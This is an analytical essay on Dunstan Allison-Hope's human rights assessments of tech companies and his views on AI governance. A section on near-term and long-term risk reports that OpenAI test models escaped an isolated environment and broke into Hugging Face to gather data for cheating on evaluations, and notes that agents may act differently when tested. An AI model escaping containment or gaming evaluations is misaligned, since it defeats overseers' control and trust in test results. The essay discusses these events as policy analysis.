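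The client also decides what to publish. In a reply carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies, acknowledged that Meta had published several country assessments, but noted that they were abbreviated and that the company was less open about more fundamental matters. Meta refused to release its India assessment, which is not on Allison-Hope's list. Its first human rights report covered India in four pages and left out the assessor's analysis and recommendations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now calls on Meta to disclose India´s Human Rights Impact Assesment* (2022).

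The complaint that assessors arrive after the damage is fair for Myanmar and for May 2021, but not for the encryption plan or the Oversight Board, which BSR assessed before Meta had settled the design. An early assessment can still change the design, so companies would do well to commission more of them, even though parts will be guesswork.

### Allison-Hope's answer to the critics

Allison-Hope is confident that all his assessments were sound, but he has doubts about relying on them. They go out of date quickly as products change, conflicts break out and people use a technology in unexpected ways. He would rather companies reviewed a list of human rights risks every year, kept talking to the people affected, and taught staff outside the human rights team to do this work. He wonders whether the training he gave had a more lasting effect than many of his reports.

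Allison-Hope also worries that people keep checking progress on recommendations that no longer make sense. The concern is reasonable, but it could give companies an easy excuse for dropping recommendations. Meta gave up on the recommendation to count hate speech by target because it had other priorities, and did not argue that the recommendation was obsolete.

He also proposes assessing whole industries. A telecommunications company may have hundreds of staff in a country but little idea of what people post online, while a social media company may know what people post but have few staff there. A measure can also be right for one company and harmful at another. For instance, a social media company can remove a single post, but an app store would have to act against the whole app. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of Meta's Expansion of End-to-End Encryption* (2022) made a similar point, describing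 many of the harms as problems for society as a whole.

In July 2021 BSR published Allison-Hope and Andersen's assessment of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies cooperate against terrorist content. His April 2023 assessment, with Andersen, Darnton and others, covered a single company, Amazon's Twitch. An assessment of the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme, in which companies share warnings about accounts that may endanger children, followed that November. Shared warnings can protect children on several services at once, but mistakes can also spread across those services, which is a good reason to assess such a scheme as a whole.

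Allison-Hope acknowledges that budgets limit how many people an assessor can consult, and that some companies don't want to hear the results. He complains that companies act as if they were doing campaigners a favour by meeting them, when usually the campaigners are doing the favour. BSR published his guide *Effective Engagement with Technology Companies* in May 2024, just after he left.

Allison-Hope thinks some of his highest-impact work was also his most criticised, because it fell short of the ideal but led to further action. He doesn't say which work he means. The Myanmar assessment would fit, since Facebook adopted a human rights policy afterwards, although the company was under pressure from many sides, so BSR can't take all the credit. Criticism alone isn't evidence of impact, and some critics asked for changes that would have improved the studies.

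### Assessments required by law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess their services' risks every year, including risks to fundamental rights, and to act to reduce them.

Allison-Hope, who worked on the first of these assessments, hoped the law would raise standards across the industry, including at companies that would never have hired someone like him. He was impatient with colleagues who scorned "mere compliance". He wrote that he favoured ticking boxes if it meant that a company had assessed its effects on human rights and consulted the people concerned. He wanted human rights teams to hold companies to the purpose of the law as well as its wording.

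He did fault the DSA for misstating the UNGPs' test of how serious a harm is, and for listing fundamental rights separately from civic discourse and public health, as though those two did not involve human rights. He feared that well-funded compliance teams would follow the law faithfully and so repeat its mistakes.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, has since reviewed these assessments from 2023 to 2025 for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Its *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026) found that outsiders were unlikely to learn much from them about how the platforms reduce risks. ECNL wanted the platforms to name specific risks instead of making vague declarations, give evidence for their claims, and explain whom they consulted and what changed as a result. It also called for more consistent attention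 to Europe's languages, a weakness also seen in Meta's handling of Arabic and Hebrew.

ECNL also urged platforms to examine fundamental rights as diligently as other risks. Allison-Hope had objected to the way the law separates the two, and its wording may partly explain the uneven treatment. On these points the published assessments required by law compare badly with the voluntary one on encryption, in which BSR explained its reasoning at length and Meta answered each recommendation. ECNL was judging what platforms publish. They may be doing better work in private, where Allison-Hope expected much of the improvement, but after three years there is little public evidence of it.

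## Work and views on artificial intelligence

Allison-Hope published his first article on AI, *Remedy against the machine*, in December 2017, five years before ChatGPT. In it, he asked how people could get redress when a machine had made a decision about them (Allison-Hope, 2017). Very few people understand how AI works, so he thought those it affects needed a say in how companies use it as well as a way to complain. He wanted someone to check whether the remedies companies were developing met the UNGPs' criteria, which require a complaints process to be accessible, predictable and transparent, among other things. A bank that can't explain why its software refused a loan, for example, would struggle to meet them.

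In May 2018, Allison-Hope and Mark Hodge went much further in *As artificial intelligence progresses, what does real responsibility look like?*, which called the UNGPs a perfect fit for the problems AI was causing, from biased algorithms to online hate speech and distorted politics. They gave the details that August in three working papers, published together as *Artificial Intelligence: A Rights-Based Blueprint for Business*.

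*Why a rights-based approach?* (Allison-Hope and Hodge, 2018) set out ten beliefs drawn from the UNGPs. One was that every company that builds, buys or uses AI has responsibilities, whatever its industry. Another was that a company should examine the business model behind a product as well as the technology. *Beyond the technology industry* (Allison-Hope and Hodge, 2018) covered companies that use AI and listed the risks and opportunities in finance, health care, retail, transport, agriculture and mining.

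The last paper was about method. According to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Implementing human rights due diligence*, it recommended that companies prepare for uncertain future harms as well as known ones, and check who their customers are. It also proposed "human rights by design", in which engineers would build protections for non-discrimination, free expression and labour rights into products from the start, as many already did for privacy.

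BSR tried some of this out at a workshop that October, focusing mostly on the future. BSR's *Four Reflections on the Human Rights Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which Allison-Hope wrote, reported more questions than answers, including whether a company could tell if an AI system's decision had affected a customer's rights, and whether it would use the same algorithms and data if it expanded into a new country. He suggested combining due diligence with scenario planning, in which a company imagines several plausible futures and works out who might suffer in each. As far as BSR knew, nobody had combined the two since the UN adopted the UNGPs.

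### Human rights standards or AI ethics principles

Companies were then writing ethical principles for AI, and Google published its own in June 2018. Allison-Hope's launch post for the three papers, BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, praised the principles' contribution to the debate and offered human rights as an improvement. When BSR published a joint paper with the World Economic Forum, he and Hannah Darnton went further and called the choice between ethics and human rights a false one. In BSR's *Responsible Use of Technology*, they described human rights as a universal foundation on which companies could make ethical judgements.

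In his March 2024 paper on leaving BSR, Allison-Hope argued more bluntly that human rights instruments far outperformed the newly written ethics frameworks and that modern technology did not need a new framework.

His reasons were that the human rights treaties provide a complete checklist, so an assessor is less likely to miss something, that they come with principles for handling conflicts between rights, as in the encryption assessment, and that they direct attention to the people most at risk. Another advantage, which he doesn't stress, is that a company can't rewrite the treaties, whereas it can choose its own ethical principles or adopt existing ones that suit it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) counted more than 1,000 AI-related standards and over 50 governance initiatives built on ethics, responsibility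 or safety principles.

Human rights campaigners had a similar complaint. Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* recalls the "toothless" ethics guidelines of 2018, but the organisation called for enforceable law. The UNGPs don't bind companies either, so a company that ignores its own ethics principles can ignore the UNGPs too. Changing the vocabulary from ethics to human rights may not achieve much by itself. Digital Watch's *Disruptive technology I* (2018) reports that Microsoft's Steve Crown, speaking at a UN forum session that Allison-Hope co-moderated that November, said the company's principles used both vocabularies and that which one it emphasised depended on the audience.

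The March 2024 paper appears to be Allison-Hope's latest public statement on AI. Sancroft's biography of him doesn't mention AI. BSR published a report on generative AI in February 2025 and lists it among Lindsey Andersen's publications, but there is no sign that he worked on it. His views described below therefore predate the most capable AI agents.

### Developers and deployers

Allison-Hope's longest-running argument is that his field pays too much attention to the companies that build AI. BSR made this case in May 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights: We Need to Talk about the Use Phase*. A month earlier, at the Skoll World Forum, he had called for other industries to get involved while AI products were still at the concept stage.

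BSR had noticed that most of its advice to technology companies was about how other people used their products. It told the companies to refuse sales to likely abusers and to set rules for acceptable use, but customers still decided what to do with the products. A shop might use AI to catch thieves and end up harassing innocent shoppers. Airlines were using facial recognition at boarding and hotels at check-in, while carmakers were sharing location data with governments. BSR asked why it spent most of its time with companies that might contribute to a harm, or merely be directly linked to it, and much less with those that might cause it.

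In 2024 Allison-Hope wrote that if he had a hundred units of effort to spend on improving technology's effects on human rights, he would give about 50 to developers and 50 to deployers, whereas the field seemed to be spending about 90 and 10. The split applies only to technology sold to businesses and governments, not to consumer products such as a chatbot that the developer runs itself. The numbers are impressions rather than measurements. He is also a little unsure about deployers' relative influence. In the heading he wrote that they have "as much" influence as developers, but in a footnote he wrote "more".

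He wants deployers to face much more scrutiny and to get help understanding the risks, which vary widely between industries. He thinks regulators should control how organisations use technology as well as how companies build it. He also wants researchers to study the resellers and systems integrators between developers and deployers, because they often understand both the product and its use. He notes that developers often can't see what their customers are doing, sometimes because of privacy controls that human rights advocates would want to keep.

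The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights has since taken up much the same subject in a 2025 report, which covers governments and businesses that buy and use AI without building it, mostly systems that do one specific task. The group found that many businesses were only beginning to understand how these systems could affect people's rights. BSR had similarly concluded that most retailers it had dealt with lacked the internal review processes of large technology companies, with H&M Group among the exceptions.

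The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) said that developers were far too free to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and money and are not best placed to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent the harm, and the law to cover the companies that create and shape the systems.

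The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Allison-Hope is discussing where experts should spend their time and the committee is discussing who should be liable. Several of the committee's examples are about use, such as prisons profiling inmates, employers flagging workers for discipline without good cause, and scanning faces in public places. The committee also wants to ban the most dangerous uses, and such a ban would bind deployers.

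They disagree about who can prevent harm, and the answer probably depends on the harm. A retailer can't easily find a bias that entered a model during training, while the developer doesn't know that the retailer has pointed the cameras at one group of shoppers.

The better argument for concentrating on developers is that thousands of companies may build on one general-purpose model. An improvement by its developer can protect all their customers, while an adviser who works with deployers has to start again with each one. That could make a lopsided split sensible, though perhaps not 90 to 10. Allison-Hope's worry about what he calls "little tech" is a reason to work with deployers as well. He has often wondered what he achieved by persuading a large company to refuse a sale if a smaller company then supplied the same product with less oversight, whereas rules for the buyer would apply whoever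 the seller was.

### Present harm and long-term risk

Allison-Hope describes two schools of thought about AI risk. People in the long-term school worry that AI at odds with human values might one day destroy or enslave humanity. He says they tend to emphasise the power of AI and society's need to adapt to it. People in the near-term school worry about bias, surveillance and discrimination now, in workplaces, criminal justice and social media. He says they emphasise the power structures around AI and want technology to work for people.

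This is slightly unfair to the long-term school, many of whose members want to slow or stop dangerous systems rather than adapt to them. He also defines artificial general intelligence too narrowly, as a hypothetical system that can do any task a human can, "with self-awareness, consciousness". An AI system could escape its operators' control without being conscious, so the definition makes the danger look more remote than it should.

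His instincts are "firmly" with the near-term school, but he doesn't think the two schools have to compete. Work on present harms, he argues, lets people test safeguards and improve regulation before the larger risks arrive. He would also borrow scenario planning and strategic foresight from the long-term school, since even the near future of AI is uncertain. These methods are useful, but they aren't the school's most distinctive contribution, and elsewhere in the paper he associates them with climate change work. He doesn't mention research on how to tell whether an AI system is deceiving its testers, or how to contain one that is.

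Some of the experience should carry over to more dangerous systems. A company that has learned to assess products before launch, report incidents and give someone the authority to stop a release will need to do the same for those systems. Regulators who have dealt with biased hiring software will at least know how to get information from a company.

The technical lessons from work on bias apply less well to loss of control. A tester finds bias by comparing a system's results for different groups of people, and the system doesn't try to hide them, but a capable AI agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Bias can cause serious harm, but there is usually time to correct the system and compensate people. After a grave loss of control, there might be no chance to learn from the mistake.

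According to *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated test environment. The models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to collect data that would help them cheat on evaluations. The independent evaluator METR investigated and published its report that August.

This was a loss of control, though far short of the destruction of humanity, and it happened a little over two years after Allison-Hope's paper. Bias and loss of control are still different problems that need different expertise, but they can no longer be divided into a present problem and a future one.

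Domino and Weedon give a recent version of the near-term view and interpret the break-in differently. They object to news coverage of "rogue" and "out-of-control" AI because it presents the risk as a property of the model and distracts from the people who set up the test. METR's investigators left governance out of their scope but described several human design decisions that contributed. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment accessing the internet in May, two months earlier.

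That detail supports Allison-Hope's case, because following up a warning is ordinary risk management, which a company can learn from dealing with smaller harms. Domino and Weedon also argue more broadly that treating AI risk as a technical problem pushes aside questions of rights, accountability and remedy. That may well be true of the public debate. In this case, clearer accountability might have led someone to act in May, but that person would still have needed to know how to contain the agents.

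Allison-Hope's own method of ranking harms by salience also gives him a reason to take the long-term school more seriously, though he doesn't apply it to a catastrophe that killed or permanently subjugated humanity. Such a catastrophe would rank highest for gravity, reach and difficulty of repair, so only its likelihood would be in dispute.

### Open and closed models

Allison-Hope has faith in human rights standards but doesn't think they settle every question. He writes that they tell a company how to do business, but not always what business to do. His main example is whether to release generative AI models openly. Anyone can download an open model and run or modify it, while the developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers and controls access. More researchers can look for faults in an open model, but criminals can also get it more easily, and the developer can't cut them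 off as it could with a closed model.

He reports that people in his field agree on these risks and benefits, but not on which option is better for human rights. He says the same of decisions to sell to the police or the military. A human rights assessment can set conditions for whichever option the company chooses, but the choice itself then depends on other factors, which he doesn't name. In practice they would often be commercial, which is presumably why some of his colleagues would like the standards to settle more of these decisions.

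He may be giving up too early. BSR's encryption assessment also began with rights on both sides and still reached a recommendation. An assessor could apply similar tests to a particular AI model, asking what people could do with it that they can't do already, and whether giving access to selected researchers would bring most of the benefits of openness. The answers would probably differ between a small translation model and a model that is very good at hacking, especially since a developer can't withdraw a model once it has been released openly.

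An episode from June 2026, which Domino and Weedon also discuss, illustrates both sides. Soon after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, a US export control directive led the company to suspend access to them. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards and use the technology for hacking, which Anthropic disputed, and the government later lifted the restrictions. Nobody could have suspended access to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. But the government gave no clear process or standard of evidence, and it could shut off a closed model for everyone by pressuring one company. People who care about human rights could reasonably worry about either the inability to withdraw an open model or the government's power to shut off a closed one.

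### A fourth pillar for the UN Guiding Principles

Allison-Hope's most ambitious proposal is to add a fourth pillar to the UNGPs, "the shared opportunity to promote human rights". Many companies take the three existing pillars to be only about avoiding harm. The fourth would cover what companies can do, often together with governments, to help people enjoy their rights. They might design products for that purpose, lobby for better laws or tell people how technology could affect their rights. The 2018 papers on AI had already suggested looking for such opportunities alongside the risks.

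He had earlier tried to fit the idea into the existing pillars by arguing that a failure to promote human rights is itself a severe risk to them. He came to think this was too subtle for business leaders, many of whom lack the time or inclination to study the UNGPs closely. In his experience, people inside companies respond better when they hear about opportunities as well as risks.

He also thought that technology companies had let their work on AI "for good" become separate from their work on risk and compliance. Staff working on AI "for good" often do so without any human rights specialists and without identifying the risks, while risk and compliance staff often hear about a product too late to change it. A shared framework might get the two groups to work together.

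Allison-Hope raises the danger of "rights-washing", in which a company advertises its good works to distract from the harm it does. For example, a company could publicise an AI tool for diagnosing disease while selling surveillance software to a repressive government. He argues that a robust framework would help counteract this by bringing more discipline to the way companies pursue these opportunities. He insists that companies could not use benefits to offset harms.

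That rule would help, but it wouldn't stop a company from putting its money and publicity into the more pleasant pillar. Companies that already publish their human rights policies but not their risks would probably be just as keen to publish their opportunities. The UNGPs' commentary already states that companies may promote human rights and that doing so doesn't offset a failure to respect them, so a fourth pillar would mostly add emphasis and detail.

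He could get much of that from separate guidance, which would be far easier to produce. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UNGPs unanimously in 2011, and if the text were reopened, governments that dislike the existing pillars might try to weaken them.
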